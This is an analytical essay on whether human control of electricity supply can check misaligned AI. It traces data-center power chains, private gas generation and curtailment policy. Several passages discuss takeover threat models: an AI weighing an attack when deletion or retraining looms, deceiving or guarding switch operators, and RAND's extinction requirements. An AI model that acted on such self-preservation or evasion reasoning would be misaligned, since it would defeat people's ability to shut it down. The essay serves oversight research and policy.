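# Electricity as a human check on misaligned AI

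## How an AI data center gets its electricity

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of specialized chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. The chips need electricity whenever they work, and people build, fuel, operate and repair nearly all the equipment that supplies it. Some writers on AI risk see this dependence on people as a safeguard against misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Their worst case is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over society's main decisions and resources against human wishes. The point of no return is the moment in a takeover after which humans can no longer regain control, whether or not they have noticed. Whether AI's need for electricity leaves humans a working off-switch until late in a takeover depends a good deal on the wires and breakers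 that supply data centers and on who owns them.

The word "off-switch" conflates two checks. The first, the power to disconnect, is people's ability to stop an AI system deliberately by cutting its electricity or fuel. It works within seconds to days, but only if somebody decides to use it, picks the right site and reaches the right equipment. The second, dependence on upkeep, is an AI system's need for human labor to operate, fuel and repair its power supply. It takes effect over days to years without anyone planning it. If the workers die, flee or strike, fuel runs out and worn parts are not replaced.

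People's ability to disconnect an AI system and the system's dependence on human upkeep are separate checks, and an argument for one often doesn't support the other. Suppose an AI system deceives the people around it so well that nobody wants to cut its power. Neither check then helps, because the same people also keep servicing the turbines. Now suppose an AI system has armed guards around its own power plant but no robots that can rebuild a turbine. Nobody can disconnect it in the short term, but it still needs its human mechanics. Dependence on upkeep gives an AI system a reason to keep people alive and working, but it doesn't obviously give those people control over the system.

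### From the power plant to the chip

Watts measure the rate of electricity use. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. The total amount used over time is measured in watt-hours. A site that draws 1 GW continuously for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh).

Most AI data centers take their power from the public grid, either through regional distribution networks or, at the larger sites, directly from the transmission system (Huang, Deb and Zareipour, 2026, *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability*). A utility or an independent power company owns each power plant, and its staff run it. Between the generator and the grid is a circuit breaker, a switch that can interrupt a heavy current, either automatically when something goes wrong or when someone orders it open. A grid operator usually handles dispatch, which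 means deciding minute by minute which plants run and at what output. The operator is ERCOT in most of Texas and PJM in a region stretching from New Jersey to parts of Illinois. Opening the breaker at one plant usually does nothing to a data center on the grid, because other plants raise their output to fill the gap.

High-voltage transmission lines carry the power over long distances. Transmission utilities own the lines and switch them on and off from control rooms, in coordination with the grid operator. The circuit breakers that disconnect a line are in the substations at each end. At New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon has built a campus for the AI company Anthropic, the utility is Indiana Michigan Power, a subsidiary of American Electric Power. According to DataCenterNews, American Electric Power worked with Amazon on the high-voltage equipment. A large site usually has more than one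 incoming line, so opening one breaker may leave it fully supplied.

The lines end at a substation beside the site, where transformers lower the voltage. This is roughly where the grid ends and the customer's system begins. The exact boundary is set during interconnection, which covers the study, permission and equipment needed to join a large user or power plant to the grid. Sometimes the utility owns the whole substation, and sometimes the customer owns and runs the transformers while the utility keeps the breakers ahead of them. These incoming breakers are the switches that cut the power, and if the utility opens all of them, the site gets nothing more from the grid. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a profile by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, describes a campus in Abilene, Texas, with eight buildings and two substations. The first substation is 200 MW and the later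 one is 1 GW. People sent to cut off the campus's grid power would have only these two places to visit.

Past the substation, private companies own nearly everything. Switchgear, rows of metal cabinets with breakers inside, splits the supply among the buildings. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, describe one kind that matters a lot here, paralleling switchgear, which ties a site's different power sources together so that the load can pass from the grid to generators on the premises. The site's operating staff control these breakers, and they don't necessarily work for the company whose model is running. At Abilene a developer called Crusoe builds the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. At New Carlisle, as Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* records, Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them. So an AI company that wanted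 to stop its own model by cutting the power might have to ask another company to do it. (It could of course try software first.)

The site operator also runs the next stage, the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which is a set of batteries and converters with breakers on both sides. In the "online" design, all the power flows through the UPS all the time. If the outside supply fails, the batteries immediately carry the load while backup generators, mostly diesel, start up.

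Because of the UPS, losing utility power doesn't by itself stop the chips. Mughees and colleagues recount that in July 2024, a fault on one transmission line in Northern Virginia led many data centers to switch to their backup systems at once, removing about 1.5 GW of demand from the grid. A similar fault in July 2026 removed more than 3 GW. The sites' own protective equipment disconnected them, without any decision by the utility, to keep the computers safe and running. How long a site can run this way depends on its batteries and fuel.

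After the UPS, low-voltage cables take the power to the racks, which are cabinets about the size of a large refrigerator. The owner of the chips usually owns the equipment in the racks. Each rack's feed has a breaker that a technician can open by hand. One rack of Nvidia's recent Vera Rubin system draws between 190 and 230 kilowatts (kW). A power supply unit in the rack and regulators on the circuit boards then convert the power to the direct current, at less than one volt, that the chips use. Mughees and colleagues give losses of 2–3 percent for distribution inside the site, 2–4 percent for the UPS, 4–6 percent for the rack's power supply and 8–12 percent for the regulators. Together, these stages lose roughly 15 to 23 percent of the power as heat.

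### When the site has its own power plant

Some data centers use behind-the-meter generation, which means power plants on the user's side of the utility meter that supply the site without using the public grid. The Abilene data center has both a direct connection to the ERCOT grid and on-site gas turbines with an initial capacity of 360 MW, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects.

A plant like that lets a site run on its own power sources while disconnected from the wider grid, which is called island operation. A site with enough capacity can then keep running even when all of the utility's breakers are open. The breakers that can still cut its power belong to the site or its power supplier, and for a gas plant, the main option left to outsiders is to cut off the fuel.

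A black start is the restart of a power plant or grid after a total shutdown, without outside electricity. Many large plants can't do this because their pumps, fans and controls need power before the generator produces any. If an islanded site has no black-start equipment, even a brief total power loss could keep it down until someone brings in electricity from outside. A site with charged batteries and a small diesel generator may be able to restart fairly easily, so it is worth checking each site.

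### Training, inference and what a cut would stop

Training, which builds a model, keeps thousands of chips working in step near full power for days or months. Meta trained LLaMA-3 405B, for example, on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips (Mughees et al.). When the chips pause to exchange results or save their progress, power demand can fall within seconds toward 20 to 25 percent of the full level and then jump straight back. Inference, which runs the finished model, responds to users' requests, so its power use varies with the time of day and the day of the week.

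Inference already uses most of the power that AI servers draw. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, assume that training accounted for about 35 percent of that power in 2024 and will account for roughly 20 percent in 2030. They take this split from a market research firm, so it is rough. Still, a shift toward inference would make cutting the power a weaker check on AI. A blackout at a training site stops the run until power returns and loses any progress since the last saved copy. But a finished model is a set of files that many sites can run at the same time, so cutting the power at one site leaves the others working.

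### How much electricity, and how many chips

Data centers of all kinds used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Consumption at AI-focused data centers grew by 50 percent. The IEA projects that all data centers together will use about 950 TWh in 2030. Their share of the world's electricity use in 2025 was about 1.7 percent, based on the total of 28,600 TWh in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (2026). The share is higher in the United States, at 4.7 percent in 2024 according to Smith and colleagues. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* explains that some estimates of global data center consumption are well above the IEA's, partly because they include cryptocurrency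 mining.

Data centers' 485 TWh a year averages out to 55 GW, and AI accounts for only part of it. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full power, cooling included, would take about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. Switching off every data center in the world would leave more than 98 percent of electricity use unaffected, though people would lose banking and email along with the AI. To spare other electricity users, operators must be able to cut off individual sites. Blacking out a whole region would also shut down hospitals, or at least force them onto backup generators.

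The largest AI data centers have now reached about a gigawatt. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first at about 1,037 MW, followed by Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's xAI, at 946 MW and Abilene at 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028 if construction goes to plan. The data center figures are for the capacity of the computing hardware, without cooling, and a site may not be using all of it. Epoch estimates them from satellite images, permits and company statements. It expects about 80 percent of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two could easily be wrong.

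Only part of a site's electricity reaches the AI chips. Epoch AI works out the share for peak operation in three steps, using specifications for Nvidia's GB200 systems. A server draws 1.53 times as much power as its AI chips, because it also contains ordinary processors and networking parts. All the computing equipment together draws 1.14 times as much as the servers. The whole site, with cooling, lighting and electrical losses, draws 1.4 times as much as the computing equipment. So

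$$1.53 \times 1.14 \times 1.4 \approx 2.44$$

and the chips get 1/2.44 of the total, or about 41 percent. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, gives 50 to 60 percent for the data centers of the biggest cloud companies. Much of the gap probably comes from the last factor. Smith and colleagues estimate an average of 1.145 for American sites that serve AI, where Epoch uses 1.4 for the hottest, busiest moments, and putting 1.145 into the same product brings the chips' share up to 50 percent.

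The same data give a fair idea of how many accelerators (the general word for AI chips) a 1 GW site can run. Epoch AI estimates that the first building at Abilene holds 50,000 GB200s, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* settles on 147 MW as the total power for each building there, cooling included. That makes

$$\frac{147{,}000\ \text{kW}}{50{,}000} \approx 2.94\ \text{kW per accelerator}, \qquad \frac{1{,}000{,}000\ \text{kW}}{2.94\ \text{kW}} \approx 340{,}000\ \text{accelerators}.$$

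As a check, 2.94 kW divided by the overhead of 2.44 is 1.2 kW, which matches the chip's rated power. Newer chips draw more, so a gigawatt runs fewer of them. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles such servers, expects a 1 GW site to hold up to 3,557 Vera Rubin racks. At 72 chips per rack, that is about 256,000 chips.

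Either number is far above what a large training run needed a few years ago. Epoch AI rates the first Abilene building as equal to 127,000 H100s, so matching the 16,000 H100s that trained LLaMA-3 405B would take less than 19 MW there, under 2 percent of a gigawatt. Curtailment, an instruction or automatic action that makes a user draw less power or none, would have to cut almost all the power at a site of that size to rule out a similar run.

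## The case that electricity remains a check until late in a takeover

The idea of controlling intelligent machines through their power supply is nearly as old as the electronic computer. On 15 May 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing gave a BBC radio talk titled *Can Digital Computers Think?* *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) reports that no recording survives, but the BBC's transcript and Turing's script do. In the talk, Turing asked where humans would be left if a machine could think more intelligently than they do. Even if people kept the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, they would feel greatly humbled as a species.

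Turing made the remark in passing while discussing human pride, and he didn't go into who would turn off the power or how they would recognize a strategic moment. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* treats the line as a joke with some common sense in it, which seems about right. In another talk from around 1951, Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, so he probably didn't think being able to turn off the power would prevent it. He was also working with a single computer at Manchester University, and cutting its power stopped it completely. Today a trained model can run at many sites at once, and the modern version of the argument relies on AI's need for human labor as well as on switches.

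### The argument in five claims

1. AI at large scale needs electricity continuously.
2. Supplying that electricity takes human labor: people run the power plants, bring the fuel, repair the lines and make the spare parts.
3. People can withhold both the electricity and the labor.
4. An AI system with long-term goals won't destroy what keeps it running, so it won't kill the people it depends on.
5. People therefore keep some leverage over AI until it is self-sufficient.

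The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra describes a milestone called self-sufficient AI, which means AI systems that have the machines and infrastructure they need and could survive and grow if all human labor stopped.

An AI system might write most of the world's software, run large companies and influence government decisions, and still need people to replace a burnt-out transformer. Replacing those people would take large numbers of robots, along with the factories and mines that supply them. If an AI system acquires these last, its need for electricity will remain a check until late in a takeover.

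Today's large data centers need continuous electricity. If the supply is cut, batteries and diesel generators only delay the moment when the chips stop. A copy of a model might survive on a few machines elsewhere, so cutting the power might not stop an AI system completely. But a system that lost its large data centers would lose most of its computing power, and with it most of the copies working on its behalf.

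Human labor is also clearly needed at present. People disagree about whether an AI system would respect that need, and whether the people who do the work could use that dependence to control the system.

### Would an AI system kill the people who keep it running?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, defends the fourth claim in an essay titled *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*. (TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution.) The essay responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who warned in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very capable AI could look like everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts argues that an AI system that did this to a society like ours would probably be killing itself too, because people run the power plants and make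 replacements for the grid's many parts when they break. The AI's chips would also wear out after about five to seven years, and making new ones depends on skills that engineers mostly learn from each other on the job.

AI Impacts grants that the AI system might work out how to do all of this on its own, but argues that it couldn't be confident of its skills until it had tried them in the real world. Robots with hands as good as a person's would greatly lower the risk of failure but not remove it, since most people have good hands and still find a skilled trade hard to learn. If an AI system killed everyone before learning these skills, its whole future would depend on work it had never done.

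How far this would deter an AI system depends on what it expects to happen if it waits. Suppose, for simplicity, that the attack itself would succeed. Let *p* be the AI system's chance of keeping itself running afterwards and reaching its goals, and let *q* be its chance of reaching them if it leaves people alone for now. A system that cares only about those goals does better by attacking when

$$p > q.$$

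AI Impacts gives good reasons to think that *p* is low today, but *q* may be low too. If the developers are about to delete the AI system or retrain it to pursue different goals, *q* could be close to zero, and then even a 5 percent chance of running the grid alone is an improvement. A credible threat to cut the power also lowers *q*, so the two checks can work against each other. If people are about to disconnect the system, it has less reason to keep them alive for upkeep, at least if it can strike before they act.

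A more patient system would test the relevant skills before it attacked. AI Impacts replies that people would be much more likely to notice this than a lie about the system's goals. Deception may leave no outward trace, whereas a semiconductor factory or a privately maintained grid is hard to miss. People might even ask the system to show that it can reproduce itself, but AI Impacts regards that as an obviously dangerous request. But the tests don't have to look like preparation for an attack. A company that hands a power plant over to AI to save on wages is running such a test itself, in public and probably with its shareholders' approval.

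The AI system might also enslave or persuade the workers it needs until it has learned to do without them. According to AI Impacts, it would have to win over all the relevant people, who live in many countries and have different outlooks, and this is much harder than winning over a small group of its own choosing. This point is fair for a system that reveals itself but less convincing for one that stays hidden, because a turbine mechanic already works for wages and doesn't have to be persuaded of anything about AI.

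Lastly, the system might not care whether it dooms itself. AI Impacts answers that the scenario assumes long-term goals, and that a system with such goals has to survive, or at least leave behind something that will pursue them. Without long-term goals, it would also have less reason to seize resources and kill everyone. AI Impacts concedes that some humans commit murder-suicide and that an AI might do something similar.

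One of the essay's readers described a more ordinary way this could happen. In the reader's scenario, a successor to ChaosGPT, a 2023 experiment in which someone gave an AI agent the goal of destroying humanity, seizes a large share of the world's computers, communications and power without thinking through what comes next. Later it needs maintenance, and nobody is left to do it. Dependence on upkeep can't deter a system that hasn't noticed it, so the deterrent described in the fourth claim works best against AI that plans well, and a weaker, more reckless system may well come first.

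A commenter at AI Impacts criticized the essay's method. The commenter agreed that a power-seeking AI would need a world fit for humans for more than zero days, and was interested in how many more. But the commenter wrote that the essay didn't help answer that question because it made no effort to "think from the AI's perspective", as somebody who had these problems and wanted to solve them. Other readers suggested some solutions. The AI system could keep a fraction of today's workforce and dispose of the rest, find a simpler way to make its hardware, or build enough automated industry to give itself years to learn repairs. A system that could kill everyone in a second would presumably have secured its power supply beforehand.

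These replies don't refute the essay's main point, that sudden extinction would be a mistake for an AI system that still needs people, but they make it much less reassuring. If the easiest route to self-sufficiency involves keeping some humans around for a few generations, as one reader expected, those humans would be safe for a while but would not be in charge.

### RAND's study of extinction

RAND, an American research institute, reached a related conclusion in its May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone,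 not whether it would want to. A global catastrophe or the collapse of society didn't count unless it killed everyone.

The team worked through three scenarios:

- In the nuclear scenario, an AI system launches all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. The team judged that this would most likely fall short of extinction. People live in too many places, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.
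- Engineered pathogens came out as a plausible route. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100 percent, but some communities would isolate themselves and the AI system would have to reach them too.
- Ordinary climate change wouldn't be enough, since people could move toward the poles. But a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic that humans make each year, could leave them nowhere to live.

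From these cases, the team identified four things an AI system would need to do. First, it would have to adopt extinction as an objective. Second, it would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. (In a separate RAND crisis scenario, AI controls water and power supplies.) Third, it would have to persuade people to help and hide what it was doing for long enough. Fourth, it would have to keep operating without human support. The team concluded that an attempt would fail if any of the four were missing, though Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all of them, perhaps without meaning to.

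An AI system needs electricity to carry on without humans. In the pathogen scenario, the system still has to hunt down the last isolated communities after society has begun to collapse. By then the people who ran the power plants are dead or in hiding, so the power supply is failing just when the system needs it for the last stage of its plan. This is a good reason to think that killing everyone is a bad idea for an AI that isn't self-sufficient.

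It is much weaker support for the claim that people keep their leverage. Controlling people is much easier than killing all of them. When the Netherlands surrendered to Germany in May 1940, the bombing of Rotterdam had killed about 1,150 people in a country of 9 million, or roughly one in 8,000. An AI system that gained control similarly, by showing enough force to make resistance look pointless, could keep the power workers at their posts for decades while it built machines to replace them, then decide what to do with the workers. RAND's requirement would hold throughout, because the AI system would still need people, but the takeover would already have succeeded.

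A long wait is risky for the AI system. As long as it relies on human workers, it has to keep them obedient or deceived, and they could strike or sabotage the plant. How strong this check is depends on whether enough workers would act together.

### Using the electricity supply before an emergency

Governments can make use of AI's need for power before a takeover. Anyone with access to a model's files can copy them to another country over a network, and smugglers can carry chips, but a site that draws hundreds of megawatts is much harder to move. A replacement would need land, cooling, transformers, a grid connection and usually permits from several authorities, and it would take a long time to build. Such sites are also hard to hide, which is partly why Epoch AI can estimate their capacity from outside.

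The simplest measure would be for a utility or regulator to ask anyone who wants a very large connection to disclose who will use the chips, whether they will be used for training or inference, and what backup generation the site will have. Hydro-Québec, the public utility in Quebec, already treats cryptocurrency mining as a separate category at 50 kW and above. If a customer requests a connection for another purpose and the utility discovers mining there within five years, it applies different charges.

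Disclosure is worth little unless someone checks it. Utilities often won't supply power to a new building until an inspector has approved the wiring, and they rely on the inspector's judgment instead of checking it themselves. AI sites could be verified the same way. A body that understands AI would confirm what the site runs and test whether its shutdown procedures work, and the utility would wait for that body's approval before supplying power.

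Making access to electricity conditional would give companies a reason to cooperate. Ireland requires new data centers to provide new generating capacity of their own, and Singapore allocates data center capacity through a government call for applications. Both policies tie data centers' access to power to public goals, though not to AI safety. These governments could add safety conditions, or offer a faster grid connection to sites that agree to have their power interrupted.

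Once a site is running, regulators could monitor it through regular reports and through alerts when its power use rises above the declared level. The European Union already collects yearly energy data from data centers with more than 500 kW of computing equipment, although it doesn't ask what the computers are doing.

Emergency curtailment is the measure closest to an off-switch, and grid operators have used it on a very large scale. During the Texas winter emergency of February 2021, ERCOT ordered cuts in demand that reached about 20,000 MW at their peak, many times what the largest AI data center uses. Kazakhstan's state electricity provider has cut off cryptocurrency miners when the grid was short of power. Hydro-Québec can tell miners to drop to 5 percent of their recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Two hours' notice is enough for managing demand on a cold evening,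 but it may be far too long against an AI system that can read the notice and copy its files elsewhere in the meantime.

The case for these measures is that they give a misaligned AI system more to arrange before it can safely make an irreversible move. It would need to secure fuel, backup power and the cooperation of site staff as well as defeating software controls. That might delay an attempt by months or years and give people more chances to notice. The measures also don't fail in quite the same way as software controls, since a breaker that a technician opens by hand still works when the monitoring software gives false readings.

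Electricity has serious limits as a check, though. Electricity generation is less concentrated than chip production, and a company can generate its own power, split its computing among several sites, describe AI work as ordinary cloud computing or move to another country. Energy regulators may have no legal authority over what a data center computes, and grid operators cannot judge whether a model is dangerous. Cutting power to a site could also shut down a hospital's records or a payment system. A government could abuse its knowledge of who uses AI, and its power to stop them, for surveillance or censorship. Controlling electricity works best on large, visible sites in a country whose authorities are willing to act, and is much less effective against dangerous AI that needs little power, is hidden or runs abroad.

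### Which check each claim supports

The power to disconnect depends on AI's need for continuous electricity and people's ability to cut it off. Human labor isn't required to keep that power. A solar farm that robots cleaned and repaired could still have a breaker that a person can reach, and opening it would stop the chips once the batteries ran down. Turing's remark and the emergency measures concern this power to disconnect.

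The need for human labor, and the claim that a far-sighted AI system would spare its workers, show only that the system depends on people for upkeep. The AI Impacts essay and the RAND study establish no more than this. The dependence gives workers leverage only if they can refuse to work, which means they must understand what they are maintaining and be free to stop. Workers can use the dependence to control the system by striking, but many of them have to act together, and the equipment may run for some time after they walk out.

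The conclusion that leverage lasts until AI is self-sufficient therefore conflates AI's dependence on human upkeep with people's ability to disconnect it. The dependence lasts that long, more or less by definition, but the ability to disconnect is not tied to self-sufficiency. It could last longer, if people can still cut the lines to a fully automated site, or end years earlier, if an AI system deceives the people at the switches or has the switches guarded. In the second case, the point of no return may pass while human crews are still repairing the grid.

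## The case that private generation and automation are removing the check

One reply to the optimistic case is that human control of electricity was a real check on AI, but companies are removing it through ordinary business decisions. A company that wants a gigawatt for its chips may have to wait years for a grid connection, so it builds its own power plant. Later it automates the plant to save on wages and avoid mistakes. People can lose the ability to disconnect an AI system this way even if the system never deceives or threatens anyone and nobody decides to make AI harder to switch off.

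Developers are in a hurry because opening a data center sooner brings in so much revenue. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a mid-2026 report from his data firm Cleanview, estimates that an AI data center earns $10–12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, opening a 1 GW site two years early would add $20–24 billion. Crusoe, the developer at Abilene, ordered 1.21 GW of turbines for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power plant. The chips those turbines could power would earn that much in about five weeks, though the price excludes fuel and construction.

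### What each decision changes

| Decision | Who outside the company can still cut the power | How long the site runs alone | Who must turn up for work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy all power from the grid | The utility and the grid operator | Until the batteries and diesel run out | Grid and power plant crews, site technicians |
| Add a gas plant and keep the grid connection | The utility for the grid's share, the gas supplier for the rest | As long as gas arrives, perhaps at reduced load | The same people, plus a crew for the gas plant |
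| Leave the grid | The gas supplier, or officials who go to the site | As long as gas and spare parts arrive | Gas suppliers, the plant's crew, site technicians |
| Automate the plant's controls | No change | No change | Fewer operators, but the same mechanics |
| Automate repairs and produce fuel or power on site | Only people who can get into the site | Until it needs a part that machines can't make | Possibly nobody at the site |

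At Abilene, which has both a grid connection and a gas plant, the first 360 MW of turbines cover less than half of what the computing hardware can draw, so the utility could still shut down more than half of the campus. But Thomas reports that the company is building about 1 GW of gas generation there. With all of that running, most of the chips would keep working even if the utility cut off the campus.

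If outsiders stop the gas at a site with no grid connection, batteries delay the effect. Meta's planned 350 MW plant in Bowling Green, Ohio, will have batteries that hold 678 megawatt-hours and deliver up to 339 MW. Fully charged, they would last two hours at that output. (Their main job is to smooth out the sudden swings in AI power demand, so they may well not be full when the gas stops.)

Private plants also tend to consist of many small machines. Meta's site in El Paso, Texas, will use 813 generators of 450 kW each to supply 366 MW, so losing one would reduce output by about 0.1 percent. Without maintenance, such a plant would deteriorate gradually. But servicing 813 engines takes workers, so a company that leaves the grid becomes more dependent on its own mechanics, at least at first. Those mechanics may have more leverage than grid workers, who can't easily strike against one data center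 without cutting off its neighbors.

Automating a power plant's controls reduces the need for operators before mechanics. The operators are the people most likely to notice something odd and shut the plant down by hand. A company could do without them and still need someone to replace a worn bearing. People would then be less able to disconnect the AI, though it would depend on human upkeep almost as much as before.

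### How much private generation there is

Developers have announced rapidly growing amounts of behind-the-meter generation. In February 2026, the first edition of Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* counted 46 US data centers with plans for 56 GW. By mid-year, Thomas had found 59 sites and about 90 GW, more than a quarter of all planned US data center capacity. By October, the total had passed 115 GW at more than 100 plants, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026).

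Most of this doesn't exist yet. Thomas's mid-2026 figures break down as follows:

| Status | Sites | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 GW | 60% |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 GW | 36% |
| Under construction | 6 | 1.1 GW | 1.2% |
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 GW | 2.2% |

In November, Newsroom America gave Cleanview's latest figures as 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction. Operating capacity has clearly grown, but the 15.8 GW probably isn't comparable with the earlier construction figure of 1.1 GW. Thomas's report put construction at about 7.8 GW when he included campuses where the buildings were going up but the generators hadn't necessarily appeared. In October, Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* reported that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled since June, while a rise from 1.1 to 15.8 GW would be about fourteenfold.

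The research firm BloombergNEF has higher totals. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported that in March the firm counted 2 GW operating and about 114 GW planned worldwide. By November it was tracking 181 GW of proposed gas plants beside data centers, 165 GW of it in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026), which cautions that the figure is not a forecast of what companies will build. Some of the best-known projects have stalled. Fermi America describes its Project Matador in Texas as under construction, but in June Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reported that satellite images had shown no noticeable work there for months, because the company couldn't raise the money without a tenant.

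The 4.9 GW from plants now operating could run at most a sixth of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that running all of them would take about 30 GW.

Nearly all of the private generation uses natural gas. The four sites operating in mid-2026 ran entirely on gas turbines: 1,498 MW at xAI's two Colossus sites, 360 MW at Abilene and 132 MW at a Vantage data center in Sterling, Virginia. Of the equipment Thomas could identify in permits or on site, gas turbines and engines from four manufacturers made up 80 percent by capacity. Fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which turn gas into electricity without burning it, made up another 14 percent. Developers often promise to add solar or nuclear power later, but BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) finds that renewables have played an extremely limited role so far.

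### Sites that leave the grid and sites that come back

Only some of these projects are meant to stay off the grid. The Monarch campus in West Virginia, the Joule campus in Utah and GW Ranch in Texas would generate all their own power, with no utility connection. GW Ranch would use more power than all of Chicago, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). None of the three was operating in mid-2026. The Vantage site in Sterling has run entirely on its own turbines since September 2025, but Vantage plans to connect it to the grid eventually. Meta's El Paso plant will run off the grid for its first five years. Meta's Bowling Green plant will also start off the grid, but it is within a few hundred feet of a large substation, and Thomas infers that Meta will connect the data center later.

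Connecting a site to the grid later doesn't necessarily restore the utility's ability to shut it down. The company will already own or rent enough generation to run the site, and Thomas expects such plants to replace diesel generators as backup power. If the utility then disconnected the site, the gas plant could run it for as long as fuel arrived, whereas an ordinary data center would have only the diesel in its tanks. BloombergNEF also warns that plants meant as a stopgap may keep running because they are cheap to operate once built. It is concerned about emissions, but the same low operating costs would also keep the site independent of the utility.

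### Why people might hand over the controls

Building a private plant doesn't put an AI system in charge of it. The argument for that step comes from *Takeover Not Required*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI campaigns for a halt to the race toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all intellectual work. The essay is part of a series in which each author speaks only for themselves.

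Its argument starts from the usefulness of AI. In 2016, Google used AI from its DeepMind laboratory to cut the energy for cooling its servers by 40 percent, and people soon come to expect gains like that. The author then imagines two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it, while the other just follows the AI. If the AI is better than human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can trade far more often. Companies also keep switching to the best model they can get. People will therefore probably have already put the first AI system able to threaten humanity in charge of a good deal of infrastructure.

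By then, removing the AI system would mean giving up large benefits. The essay gives the example of a hospital that saves 100 lives a week without AI and 200 with it, where going back would look like killing 100 patients a week. The essay concludes that people could physically shut everything down but won't agree to, so "we can just shut it down" is a fabricated option. As evidence, it cites the response to Thomas Edison's death in 1931. The US government considered cutting electric power nationwide for two minutes as a tribute, but critics objected to the cost and the danger, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary dimming of the lights.

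The trading example fits power plants only loosely. A bad trade loses money, but a bad command can wreck a turbine that takes years to replace, so plant owners have a strong reason to keep checking. Many utilities are also regulated monopolies, with little competition to push them to skip checks. That pressure is probably strongest at private plants that serve AI companies, since those companies are racing one another.

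The Edison story is also weak evidence, because cutting power as a tribute has no benefit to weigh against the damage. ERCOT already had the authority to order the Texas power cuts of 2021, so it didn't need a national consensus. That counts against the essay's pessimism about shutdowns, but it is also a reason to worry about off-grid sites, where the grid operator can't cut the power.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues more broadly that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because of deliberate choices, such as voting and boycotts, and partly because these systems can't work without human labor. A government that needs its citizens to pay taxes and staff the police has to keep them reasonably content. If AI does this work more cheaply, that need disappears, even if no AI system plans it. Automating a power plant likewise makes its owner less dependent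 on human labor. It also weakens deliberate control if fewer people are left who can carry out an order to disconnect the site.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment." When people expect AI to take over a job, companies stop training workers for it and young workers avoid it. At a power plant, the skill of running the equipment by hand could therefore vanish before the software is good enough to run the plant unsupervised. The plant might officially keep a manual mode for years after the last person who could use it had retired.

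These accounts may underrate resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe changes that reinforce one another but hardly any that counteract them, as though society would slide toward disaster without serious opposition. Private power plants have met considerable opposition. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a 2.45 GW site for OpenAI and Oracle. Gulf News' *AI data centers drive off-grid gas boom, rivaling Mexico’s power capacity* reports that the civil rights group NAACP has sued xAI over its turbines in Mississippi.

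But the opponents mostly care about pollution, noise and bills, and a company can satisfy them without giving up any control over its power supply. At Project Jupiter, local opposition helped persuade the developers to replace the planned turbines with fuel cells. The fuel cells emit about 92 percent less nitrogen oxide, but the power supply would still be private.

### From public to private hands

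A gas plant beside a data center still has breakers, valves and a crew. Private ownership changes who gives the crew its orders, so the ability to cut the power passes from public to private hands before anything removes it.

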